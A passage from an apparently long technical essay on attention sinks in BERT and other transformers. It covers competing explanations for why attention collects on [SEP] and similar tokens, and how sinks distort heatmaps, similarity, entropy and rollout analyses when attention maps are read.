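With $a = -0.03$ and $b = 1$, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The table shows the results for different values of $a$. Perplexity measures prediction error. At a perplexity of 4.49, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.49 equally likely tokens. The largest activation is the greatest absolute value in the output of the attention layers, averaged over the validation data.

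| Lower stretch $a$ | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity after 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| −0.005 | 4.44 | 407 | 75 |
| −0.01 | 4.35 | 198 | 7.1 |
| −0.015 | 4.37 | 39 | 4.54 |
| −0.03 | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| −0.04 | 4.51 | 20 | 4.65 |

Setting the lower end to −0.03 reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and slightly improved perplexity. Stretching only the upper end, with $b = 1.03$, left the largest activation at 741. Allowing exact zeros therefore almost eliminated the outliers, but allowing exact ones made no difference.

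With clipping, the weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1. If $a$ is below about −0.008, a row that spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens becomes all zeros, so the head outputs zero without needing a sink. The outliers nearly disappeared only when $a$ was below this threshold. This fits the no-op account well, but clipped weights also stop passing on a gradient, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the zeros.

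The result shows that the outliers depend on the standard softmax and that BERT doesn't need them to predict words well, but not that the sinks disappeared. Bondarenko and colleagues compared example maps and found that heads in the retrained models can still perform partial no-ops, with large weights closer to 1 and small weights more diffuse than before. They didn't measure how much attention [SEP] received before and after. A BERT model without outliers may therefore still have vertical stripes in its attention maps.

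### Gated attention

Gated attention gives a head another way to contribute almost nothing. A small network computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, from each token's vector, and the model multiplies the head's output for that token by the gate. When the gate is near 0, the attention weights hardly affect the result, so the head doesn't need a sink or a large score gap.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT with several gate designs. The best one lowered the largest activation from 735 to 39 with a perplexity of 4.45, and the others lowered it to between 58 and 177. In OPT-125m, a small decoder, gates lowered the largest activation from 340 to between 33 and 47 in otherwise identical training. Clipped softmax didn't help that decoder, and the researchers had no explanation.

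In their 2026 survey, Su and colleagues report that input-dependent gates have reduced attention sinks, improved performance and limited the damage from quantisation. They describe efforts to remove sinks as the newest part of the field, with most of the work done since 2025. If sinks fade once a head can switch itself off directly, their function was probably in large part to switch heads off. But the survey's summary covers transformers in general, so it doesn't establish that a gate would remove the [SEP] sink from BERT.

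A gated model's attention maps also need more careful reading because they don't include the gate. A row may show a clear link between two words even though the gate has reduced the head's output to almost nothing.

### [SEP] as a store of information

Another explanation is that [SEP] collects information about its half of the input, which other tokens can then read. This would be plausible because [SEP] has no word content to preserve, so its vector has room for a summary, and a token could get that summary from one place instead of from dozens of words. BERT's next-sentence task also requires comparing the two halves.

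Clark and colleagues doubted this explanation. To build a summary, [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the words of its segment. They found instead that heads put more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] on [SEP] itself and the other [SEP] token. By contrast, [CLS] attends broadly in the last layer, just before the next-sentence classifier uses its vector.

[SEP] could still collect information in the first few layers, before it becomes a strong sink, and other tokens could read it later. The gradient test also counts against this, since reading useful information from [SEP] should affect the loss. However, Clark and colleagues used only the loss from masked-word prediction, and a summary of a segment might mainly help with next-sentence prediction. Repeating the test with the next-sentence loss would show whether it does.

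The model that Bondarenko and colleagues trained with the standard softmax developed large outliers, even though its only training objective was masked-word prediction. If those outliers come from sinks, then sinks can form in BERT without the next-sentence task.

### Start and end tokens as reference points

Ruscio and colleagues propose that sinks act as reference points, giving all tokens a shared coordinate system. Attention scores depend on the angles between vectors, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it may help to represent every token relative to the same few points. In their account, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have one such point at each end of the input.

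This account covers sinks at both the start and end tokens, and the shift from one to the other in deeper layers. In both encoders, all the early-layer heads that specialised in one token specialised in the start token, and all those in later layers specialised in the end token. The no-op account explains why a head would need a sink, but not why early heads use [CLS] and later ones [SEP].

Ruscio and colleagues compared the direction of the sink's value vector with the direction in which the token vectors changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 in BERT and 0.94 in XLM-RoBERTa, where 1 means the same direction. This could mean that tokens use the sink as a reference point, but it doesn't establish that they do. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an output made up almost entirely of a tiny sink vector would also score close to 1.

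They also found that the attention distributions in BERT's middle layers differed more from one another after the sinks were removed. Any column with high attention weights in every row makes the rows look alike, whatever its purpose, so the no-op account predicts the same result.

In their training evidence, which comes from the Pythia decoders rather than from encoders, these structures appear in the earliest steps, before task performance settles. Early appearance would be consistent with a basic role in organising the vectors, but also with heads that have not yet learned anything useful and do less harm when they do nothing. None of these measurements tests how changing the sink affects the model's predictions.

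### Protection against over-mixing

Each attention layer mixes information between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses the differences between words. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this process in decoders.

A small change to one input token can affect the final vector of another. An upper limit on this effect multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then adds up the products. If every token gives a share $s$ of its attention to a sink that contributes nothing, only $1 - s$ is left for each step between words. At a share of 0.5, a path with three such steps has at most an eighth of the strength it could have without the sink. The residual stream still preserves each token's own information.

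To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. Sinks were also more common in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

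The account should also apply to encoders, because mixing doesn't require a causal mask. Every token in BERT can exchange information with every other token in every layer, so protection from mixing could be even more useful there. But base BERT has only 12 layers, compared with 126 in the largest Llama model.

Barbero and colleagues trained decoders with about 120 million parameters on inputs of different lengths. The models trained on long inputs developed strong sinks, while those trained on inputs of only 128 tokens had almost none. Short training inputs evidently don't have the same effect in an encoder. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT, with 109 million parameters, on inputs of at most 128 tokens, and the version with the standard softmax still developed large outliers and heads with the no-op pattern.

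The comparison isn't decisive, because the models also differ in their special tokens and training. Every BERT input contains [CLS] and [SEP], and Barbero and colleagues found that a fixed first token strengthens sinks. With training inputs of 2,048 tokens, 91% of the heads in their small decoder met the sink threshold of 30% average attention when the beginning token was always first, compared with 65% when it wasn't. A fair test would be to train small encoders and decoders on the same amount of text, with the same fixed tokens and range of lengths.

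Over-mixing is compatible with the no-op account, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way to build approximate no-ops. The no-op account explains what a head does when it has nothing to add to a token, and over-mixing suggests why deep models would benefit from many such heads.

### Sinks that mark tokens

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that sinks can label groups of tokens. In its "catch, tag, release" mechanism, a group of tokens attends to the same sink, and the sink's value vector adds a common component to each of them. This component stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to distinguish the group from other tokens.

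Their main example is a head in layer 3 of the decoder Phi-3 Medium that has two sinks. When they reduced the head's output vectors to a few principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), the tokens formed groups according to the sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared methods that shrink a model by removing half its parameters. Two methods that lost some of the sinks performed worse than one that preserved them, and the difference grew with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Such labels could plausibly help the model keep these examples apart. But the methods also change much more than the sinks, so the lost sinks may not have caused the worse performance.

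They also give a mathematical example of a two-layer decoder that averages the numbers after a separator. All the later numbers attend to the separator and receive a large common component, which the second layer uses to select them for the average. The theorem shows that one choice of parameters solves the task this way, not that training must find it. The example also relies on the causal mask, which prevents numbers before the separator from attending to it. They call the separator [SEP], but in BERT every token can attend to both [SEP] tokens.

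A sink can label other tokens only if its value vector noticeably changes them, which is the opposite of what a no-op requires. BERT's segment embeddings already mark the two halves of the input, so a label for the segment would add little. The small gradients from layer 5 onwards also suggest that masked-word prediction depends little on what [SEP] adds there. Labelling is more plausible in the earlier layers, where the gradients for [SEP] are larger. Zhang and colleagues offer their account alongside the others, suggesting that the no-op account describes the sink on the first token and theirs describes the sinks that appear later in a text.

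They also mention an older idea, that sinks supply a constant that the attention layers otherwise lack. If every token attends to a sink with the same value vector, the head adds that vector to all of them. BERT has less need for this because its value vectors already include a learned constant, which the simplified formula for a head leaves out. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so this constant reaches every output in full, however the weights are distributed. A sink could still help by adding a constant to only some tokens.

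### Sinks without a causal mask

Sinks can form in large models without a causal mask or a fixed special token. Rulli and colleagues found them in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text step by step. In LLaDA-8B, whitespace and mask tokens each made up about 37% of the detected sinks. In some deep layers, the masked tokens attended to one sink and the tokens already filled in attended to another.

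The positions also depend on how a model was trained. In Dream-7B, which started from a decoder's weights, sinks often began at the rightmost masked token and moved left as the text filled in. In MMaDA-8B, most sinks stayed in place. All three models use rotary position embeddings, so the embedding type alone can't explain where sinks form. Rulli and colleagues suggest that training and token frequency also matter.

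They then blocked attention to the strongest sinks in each head. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama-3.1-8B is a decoder, included for comparison.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
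| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Blocking one sink lowered the diffusion models' performance by one to three percentage points, while the decoder failed almost completely. The diffusion models' small drop fits the no-op account if the blocked attention moves to other tokens with small value vectors. A diffusion model has many such candidates, including mask tokens and whitespace, and its performance falls further when ten are blocked. The small drop is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model depends on one particular reference point, although several points could replace each other.

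Part of the robustness may come from the method. Rulli and colleagues blocked the tokens that had been sinks at the previous step, and in models whose sinks move, some of these tokens may no longer have been sinks. MMaDA-8B is the better test because its sinks mostly stay in place, and its score fell by only one point. The diffusion models also first fill in the tokens they predict with the most confidence, so they can postpone a prediction that the missing sink has made uncertain. BERT processes its input once and cannot postpone predictions, so how well it tolerates losing [SEP] remains an open question.

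### Separating the explanations

Several of these accounts can be true together. Over-mixing gives a reason for no-ops, and different layers may use special tokens for different purposes. For a given head, though, the accounts differ on whether the sink's value vector contributes anything the model needs.

An experiment on BERT could test this by replacing the value vectors of [SEP] while leaving every attention weight as it is. One version would set them to zero, and another would replace them with their average over many texts. The researcher would then measure both masked-word and next-sentence prediction. The accounts predict different results:

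| Account | Value vectors set to zero | Value vectors replaced by their average |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Little change | Little change |
| Constant or reference point | Predictions get worse | Little change |
| Store of segment information | Predictions get worse, mainly for next sentences | Predictions get worse |
| Label for groups of tokens | Predictions get worse | Little change if each [SEP] keeps its own average |

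Blocking attention to [SEP] would be less informative. The weight would move to the words, and every account predicts that this could do harm.

The experiment doesn't show whether the sink acts as a constant or a reference point, or whether over-mixing is the reason for the no-ops. Answering these questions requires training new encoders with and without gates, at several depths and input lengths, and measuring the attention to [SEP] in each. If the sink only turns heads off, it should fade in every gated model. If it remains strong, it probably has another function, such as serving as a reference point. If no-ops protect against over-mixing, the gates should close more often in deeper models and on longer inputs.

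## How a sink flattens the rest of the picture

A sink makes the rest of an attention map harder to read. Plotting software usually gives the darkest colour to the largest weight in the map, and in many of BERT's heads that weight is on [CLS] or [SEP]. The weights between words then get the palest colours. The same large weights also dominate many of the numbers that researchers calculate from attention maps.

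### Two rows of an invented map

For the sentence "the cat that chased the mouse was tired", BERT's input has 11 tokens:

[CLS] the cat that chased the mouse was tired . [SEP]

The table gives invented weights for two rows of one map. In row A, "chased" attends noticeably to its object, "mouse". In row B, "tired" attends to "cat" more than to any other word, but nearly all of its attention goes to [SEP].

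| Key token | Row A, for "chased" | Row B, for "tired" |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| [CLS] | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Top word | 0.12 ("mouse") | 0.010 ("cat") |
| Each of the other eight tokens | 0.0075 | 0.000625 |

The content tokens here are the eight words and the full stop. In both rows, the top word gets 16 times as much weight as each of the other content tokens. The preference for it is therefore equally strong, and the rows differ only in how much total attention the content tokens receive.

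Plotting software first rescales the weights to a range from 0 to 1 and then looks up a colour for each. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization*, a guide to a common Python plotting library, describes a linear rescaling as the default. If the scale has 256 levels and starts at a weight of zero, a weight $w$ gets the level

$$\text{level}(w) = 255 \times \frac{w}{w_{\max}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in the plot. In a plot of row A alone, the maximum is 0.80. "Mouse" gets level 38 and the other words get about 2, which is hard to tell from an empty cell. With both rows in the plot, the maximum rises to 0.98. "Mouse" drops to 31, "cat" in row B gets about 3, and the other words in that row round to 0. A reader would see a relation between "chased" and "mouse" but none between "tired" and "cat".

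The linear scale correctly shows that "tired" attends only weakly to any single word, but this does not mean it attends to all the words equally.

The largest weight in the whole map sets the top of the color scale, so one row can also make all the others look faint. If [SEP] puts 0.92 of its attention on itself and no other row has a weight above 0.30, the darkest cell outside the [SEP] row reaches only about a third of the color range.

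In a long input, even a moderate sink is enough to flatten the rest of the map. If two [SEP] tokens each get 0.25 of the attention in an input of 128 tokens, the other 126 tokens average 0.004, or level 4. The [SEP] columns may be too narrow to notice, so the map looks pale for no obvious reason. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), a study of image models, handles this in 257-token maps by reordering the tokens, enlarging the sections with the sinks and showing only a sample of the rest.

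A sink can also hide which part of an input gets the most attention apart from the sink itself. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports removing the image sinks from models that answer questions about pictures. In four of the models, the most-attended image token was never inside the target area before the removal. Afterwards, it was inside that area in 16% to 72% of the images, although the attention to the area stayed the same.

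### The same loss in line drawings

*AttentionViz* (2023), an interactive tool, draws larger weights as more opaque lines. If a black line on a white background has an opacity equal to its attention weight, the line from "chased" to "mouse" darkens the background by 31 of 255 levels, and the lines from "chased" to the other words each darken it by about 2. The line from "tired" to "cat" darkens it by about 3.

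The scale for line darkness always runs up to 1, whatever the largest weight in the map. When the softmax puts most of the weight on [SEP], the lines to other tokens are therefore faint. Hiding the line to [SEP] makes the drawing less crowded, but the remaining lines get darker only if the software also rescales them.

Some lines in Clark and colleagues' drawings of attention are too faint to see, and one drawing leaves out attention to [SEP] for clarity. That drawing shows the sixth head of layer 9, in which prepositions attend to their objects with 76.3% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for a simple rule based on position. Heads with a clear linguistic pattern can therefore have sinks strong enough to clutter a drawing.

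Drawing only the largest weights creates a different problem. *AttentionViz* shows only the top two weights of each token in its plots of single heads, to keep the lines readable. In the example, these go to [SEP] and to "mouse" or "cat", so the plot would show both relations. If the input had two texts, a token's two lines could both go to [SEP] tokens, and the relations between words would disappear.

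### Similarity and entropy

Researchers often compare attention maps by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two rows with the same proportions and 0 for two rows with no tokens in common:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Suppose one head produces row A, and another produces the same row except that "cat" gets the 0.12 and "mouse" gets 0.0075. The first head would link the verb to its object and the second would link it to its subject. The cosine similarity of the two rows is still 0.98, because [SEP] alone contributes 0.64 to both the numerator (0.643) and the denominator (0.655). Without [CLS] and [SEP], the similarity is 0.15.

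The sink can also make two similar rows look different. If [CLS] and [SEP] swap weights while the words keep theirs, the similarity drops to 0.07.

Kovaleva and colleagues used this measure to study fine-tuning, flattening each attention map into a list of weights and comparing the lists from the pretrained and fine-tuned models. High similarity in BERT's middle layers, where [SEP] gets the most attention, is weak evidence that attention between words stayed the same. The low similarity they found in the last two layers could come from changes in attention between words, changes in the sinks, or both. Reporting the change in sink mass separately from the similarity of attention between words would help distinguish these cases.

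*Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that all tokens give similar attention to the sinks in the top layers. This makes rows within one map look alike too. Rows A and B have a similarity of 0.99 even though their top words differ.

Entropy, which measures how widely a query token spreads its attention, has a related problem. Let $m$ be the sink mass, $H_S$ the entropy of the attention among the special tokens and $H_C$ the entropy among the content tokens, each calculated as if its group were the whole input. The row's total entropy is then

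$$H = \big[-m \ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)\big] + m H_S + (1-m) H_C$$

Total entropy weights the spread among the content tokens by the content mass, $1-m$. Rows A and B have the same $H_C$, 1.33, but the total entropy is 0.80 in row A and 0.13 in row B. If the 0.18 that "chased" gives to content tokens were spread evenly instead of concentrated on "mouse", the entropy of row A would rise only to 0.96. The same change would raise row B from 0.13 to 0.14. A drop in average entropy from one layer to the next may therefore mean only that the sink has become stronger.

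### Averages and groups of heads

Averaging a layer's 12 heads into one map can hide a head that behaves differently. Suppose that for the query token "chased", eleven heads put 0.90 on [SEP] and 0.01 on each of the other ten tokens, while the twelfth puts 0.60 on "mouse" and 0.04 on each of the others. In the average, [SEP] gets 0.83 and "mouse" gets 0.06, which is level 18 of 255 on a linear color scale with [SEP] at the maximum. The layer appears to attend mostly to [SEP] with a slight preference for "mouse", but none of its heads does that.

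The twelfth head supplies 85% of the average weight on "mouse". Heads with weak sinks place more attention on words, so they largely determine the words' weights in a layer average.

Sinks also affect attempts to sort heads into types. Guan, Leng and colleagues, in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, described each of the 384 heads in large BERT by 21 numbers. Four are the average attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, one is attention to the token itself, and 16 are attention to other tokens at different distances. An algorithm that groups points by their distance from each other then found four types:

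| Type | Share of heads | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | Broad attention, little to special tokens |
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby tokens, with some vertical stripes |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant tokens and special tokens |
| Vertical | 13% | Mostly special tokens |

Giving the special tokens their own features makes the sinks easy to identify, but the sinks still affect the grouping. The 21 features add up to 1, so attention to a special token leaves less for the others. Suppose one head attends only to nearby words and another only to distant words, and each kind of word has a single feature. Without sinks, the distance between the two heads is 1.41. If both put 0.8 of their attention on [SEP], the distance shrinks to 0.28, and the algorithm is more likely to group them together.

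When Guan and colleagues fitted the groups on random halves of the data, over 95% of the heads stayed in the same group. The grouping is therefore repeatable, but one based mainly on sink mass could be just as stable. Groupings with three or five groups were also stable, though the researchers couldn't interpret them.

Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Heads in the same layer often had similar distributions. They suggested that dropout, which randomly removes some attention weights during training, might lead heads to duplicate each other. A shared sink could also contribute to the similarity. The two versions of row A have a divergence of 0.06 when [CLS] and [SEP] are included, and 0.33 among the content tokens alone. Repeating the comparison on content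 tokens would show how much of the similarity within layers comes from the sinks.

### Multiplying maps across layers

Attention rollout tries to trace information from the last layer back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to obtain a matrix $A_l$. They mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream, and multiply the results across the layers:

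$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I$$

A sink gains weight with each multiplication. If every word gives it a share $s$ in every layer and the sink attends only to itself, its share of a word's rollout after $L$ layers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^L$$

With $s = 0.5$ and 12 layers, the sink's share is 97%. If a tenth of the sink's own attention goes back to the words, its share is still 82%. *ASAP* (2026), a paper about image models, describes the process as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. In this chain, the sink is a state that attracts and accumulates weight.

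Rollout treats attention weights as proportions of transferred information, so it overstates the contribution of a token with a small value vector. The high shares for [SEP] therefore don't mean that 97% or 82% of the information comes from it.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, plotted rollout for three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and three decoders. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps looked alike for different texts. They then split the rollout by the number of attention steps in each path, with the residual stream carrying the information through the other layers. The sinks were weakest in the one-step maps and stronger in the two-step maps. This fits the calculation above. With a sink share of 0.5, half of the weight stays on the words after one attention step, a quarter after two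 and less than 2% after six, the average number of steps in a 12-layer model.

They also trained an image classifier to recognise 1,000 sentences from the attention maps of BERT and RoBERTa, then tested it on maps from the base-sized ELECTRA. It identified the right sentence for 95% of the one-step maps but only 14% of the rollout maps. Before the test, they had set extreme values in each row to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the stripes after repeated mixing therefore didn't restore the information that the mixing had obscured.

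Rollout can still be useful. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a small encoder trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each input token, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. In a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned on sentiment, they compared both with a gradient-based measure of importance, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the lower correlations to sinks, but the strong result from the small encoder doesn't carry over to every model.

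### Colour scales that keep every token

A different colour scale can make the words visible again, but it doesn't change the similarity, entropy and rollout figures. The special tokens may matter to the model, which is one reason to keep them in the picture. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cautions that if they do, conclusions drawn only from attention between words may not be justified.

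The table shows how far along the colour range each weight from the example falls on four scales. The third scale runs from 0 to 1 for [SEP] and ends at 0.12 for the other tokens.

| Weight | Linear to 0.98 | Capped at 0.20 | Separate scale for [SEP] | Logarithmic, 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] in row A, 0.80 | 82% | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| "mouse" in row A, 0.12 | 12% | 60% | 100% | 77% |
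| Other words in row A, 0.0075 | 0.8% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
| [SEP] in row B, 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| "cat" in row B, 0.010 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 50% |
| Other words in row B, 0.000625 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 20% |

A capped scale gives the darkest colour to every weight at or above a chosen limit. It works well for comparing attention between words across many heads, if all the maps use the same limit. But with a limit of 0.20, a weight of 0.20 looks the same as one of 0.98, so the reader can't tell how strong the sink is. The colour bar should mark the limit.

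The plotting library seaborn can also choose the cap automatically, with a "robust" option that sets the limits by quantiles instead of by the smallest and largest values. This is more likely to help with long inputs. A single [SEP] column makes up 9% of an 11-token map, so a cap at the 98th percentile would probably still be a [SEP] weight. In a 128-token map, two [SEP] columns make up only 1.6% of the cells, and the same cap could fall just below their weights.

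Giving the sink column its own colour scale shows both the size of the sink and the pattern among the words. This works well for examining a single head closely. But "mouse" at 0.12 can look darker than [SEP] at 0.80, so the two parts need clearly different colours and separate colour bars.

Scaling every column separately changes the map much more. *LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025), a study of decoders used for translation, rescales the weights in each source word's column to run from 0 to 1. This reduces the influence of tokens with large weights and shows which target words attend most to a given source word. According to a footnote, the rescaled values no longer represent the actual attention weights. If rows A and B were the whole map, "chased" would appear to attend as strongly to "the" as to "mouse", because both columns have their maximum in row A.

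With a separate colour scale for each panel, a strong sink in one head doesn't fade the maps of the others. Many heatmap grids are drawn this way by default, because seaborn takes the limits from the data unless the user sets them. *MINT* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, rescales each attention map so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This makes the shape of each head's pattern easier to see, but the words remain hard to see in a panel that has its own strong sink. It can also turn tiny differences into bold stripes. In the earlier example of a nearly even map, the columns at 0.90% would get the darkest colour and those at 0.77% the lightest. Readers therefore can't compare colours across panels without checking each colour bar.

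A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal distances. In both rows, the top word is 30% of the range above the others, which shows that the two preferences are equally strong. The scale is good for finding faint patterns, but it also makes weak weights look substantial: 0.0075 is almost halfway up the range, and "mouse" looks close to [SEP] although it gets less than a sixth as much weight. Positions also depend on the lower limit, and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 moves the weight of 0.0075 from 47% to 29% of the range. Exact zeros, such as those from a causal mask, can't be placed on the scale and need their own colour.

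A square-root scale is a compromise. With the maximum at 0.98, it puts "mouse" at 35% of the range, the other words in row A at 9%, and "cat" in row B at 10%. Matplotlib's documentation recommends telling readers about power-law scales, because readers know them less well than linear or logarithmic ones.

For a sentence this short, Seaborn can also write the weight in each cell of the plot, so readers can check a colour against its value. Three decimal places are enough to distinguish "cat", at 0.010, from the other words in row B, which appear as 0.001.

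## Excluding special tokens before reading a map

Changing the colour scale leaves the sinks in every average and similarity score, so many researchers remove [CLS] and [SEP] from an attention map before they read it. They use "exclude" for several operations, some of which change only the picture while others change the model's computation. Researchers do not always state which one they used.

### Hiding, renormalising and removing

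Hiding a column doesn't change the other weights. If a reader hides the [CLS] and [SEP] columns in row A (the row for "chased" in the invented map), "mouse" keeps its weight of 0.12. The visible weights now sum to 0.18, the content mass, instead of 1.

Renormalising divides each visible weight by that sum, so that the row sums to 1 again.

Removing a token from the input means running the model again on the shortened text. The model then computes new vectors and attention weights, so the resulting map does not describe the original run.

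| Operation | What changes | Sum of a visible row | New run of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding columns | Only the picture | The content mass | No |
| Renormalising | The displayed weights | 1 | No |
| Removing tokens from the input | The computation itself | 1 | Yes |

### What a renormalised map describes

A renormalised map is exactly the map that the head would produce if a mask blocked the dropped tokens in that head alone. Let $C$ be the set of key tokens that stay and $z_{ij}$ the scaled score before the softmax. Then

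$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{l \in C} \alpha_{il}} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}/Z_i}{\sum_{l \in C} e^{z_{il}}/Z_i} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \in C} e^{z_{il}}}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{z_{il}}$$

The total $Z_i$ cancels, which leaves a softmax over the tokens in $C$. Masking the other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity gives the same expression. The proof assumes that the scores $z_{ij}$ stay the same, so it holds only if the head receives the same input vectors with and without the mask.

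The output of the head does change. Write $o'_i$ for the output of the masked head, $S$ for the dropped tokens and $m_i$ for their share of the attention. The original output was

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j + (1 - m_i)\, o'_i$$

If the dropped tokens have value vectors close to zero, the original output is about $1 - m_i$ times the masked output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this for decoders and treats $1 - m_i$ as an implicit gate on the head's output. The masked output would be 5.6 times as long as the original in row A and 67 times as long in row B.

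Suppose a researcher now masks [SEP] in every head of BERT at once. The first layer's maps equal the renormalised ones, because its heads still receive the original vectors. But those heads produce different outputs, so the second layer computes its queries and keys from different vectors. From the second layer on, any weight can differ from the corresponding weight in the renormalised map. Each of a sentence's 144 renormalised maps therefore shows the effect of masking [SEP] in one head alone, and no single run would produce them all.

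Removing a token from the input can change even the first layer's attention maps. Without [CLS], every other token moves one place to the left and gets a different position vector. Removing the final [SEP] of a single text doesn't change the other tokens' positions, so the first-layer maps still match the renormalised ones and the differences begin in the second layer. BERT was also pretrained only on inputs with these tokens, so it may behave unusually without them. Removal can show what a token does for the model, as when Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence token from Gemma 7B, but it is a poor way to study the attention between words in an ordinary run.

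### Rows A and B after renormalising

Without [CLS] and [SEP], the two invented rows become identical apart from which word comes first:

| | Row A, for "chased" | Row B, for "tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Content mass before renormalising | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| Top word, renormalised | 0.667 ("mouse") | 0.667 ("cat") |
| Each of the other eight tokens, renormalised | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Factor applied to every weight | 5.6 | 67 |

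The renormalised map correctly shows that the top word in each row leads by a factor of 16, but it no longer shows that "chased" gave the content tokens twelve times as much attention as "tired" did. A reader who sees only this map would conclude that the head links "tired" to "cat" as strongly as "chased" to "mouse".

A renormalised map should therefore show each row's content mass beside it, such as in a narrow extra column or as numbers in the margin. Rows with very little content mass should appear in grey. The cut-off is a judgement, but the factor in the last line of the table helps in choosing one. With a cut-off of 0.05, no coloured row has had its weights multiplied by more than 20. Row A would stay in colour and row B would turn grey.

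Renormalising also magnifies small errors, and a larger factor magnifies them more. If someone saved the weights of row B to three decimal places, "cat" would have 0.010 and each of the other eight tokens 0.001. After renormalising, "cat" would get 0.56 instead of 0.67, which is 10 times the weight of each other token instead of 16 times.

Renormalising divides every weight in a row by the same positive number, so it preserves the order of the content tokens in that row and the ratios between their weights. However, it can change how words rank by the total attention they receive, which is the sum down each column. In the raw rows, "mouse" receives 0.121 in total and "cat" 0.0175, about a seventh as much. In the renormalised rows, both receive 0.708.

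### Choosing the tokens to drop

The simplest rule is to drop tokens by name. Everyone who applies it to the same model drops the same columns in every layer. But the names depend on the model. RoBERTa uses `<s>` and `</s>` where BERT uses [CLS] and [SEP], so a filter written for BERT removes nothing from RoBERTa's maps. A filter for every special token can remove too much, because it also drops [MASK], the position some encoders use to predict the answer.

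A token excluded by name is also not always a sink. In the BERT that Sharma and colleagues trained on Java code, [CLS] and [SEP] received little attention in every layer. Excluding them there changes the map less than excluding a sink would, and does less to reveal attention to the words.

An exclusion list can also miss a sink. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used decoders, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Excluding only that token can still leave other sinks in the map. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found further sinks in six of the 11 decoder families they examined. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Such sinks lasted for two to 22 layers. They were usually tokens with little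 meaning, but they could occur anywhere in the text, so neither a token's name nor a fixed position would have identified them.

Wong and colleagues found these tokens by setting a threshold on the attention weights. In an encoder, a researcher can do the same with the average share of attention that each token receives. This can be circular. If the main noun of a sentence passes the threshold because the head attends to nouns, dropping it removes the pattern that the map should show. It is safer to measure the shares on a separate set of texts and drop only kinds of token, such as full stops, that are sinks across many of those texts.

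Dropping different tokens in different layers also makes the layers harder to compare. Removing a column raises a word's renormalised weight even if the head's original attention to that word is unchanged. If [CLS] is dropped from the early layers and [SEP] from the middle ones, part of any change between layers comes from the filter. For most work on BERT, I would therefore drop both tokens by name in every layer, measure the attention that is left, and decide separately how to handle any remaining sink.

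### Punctuation

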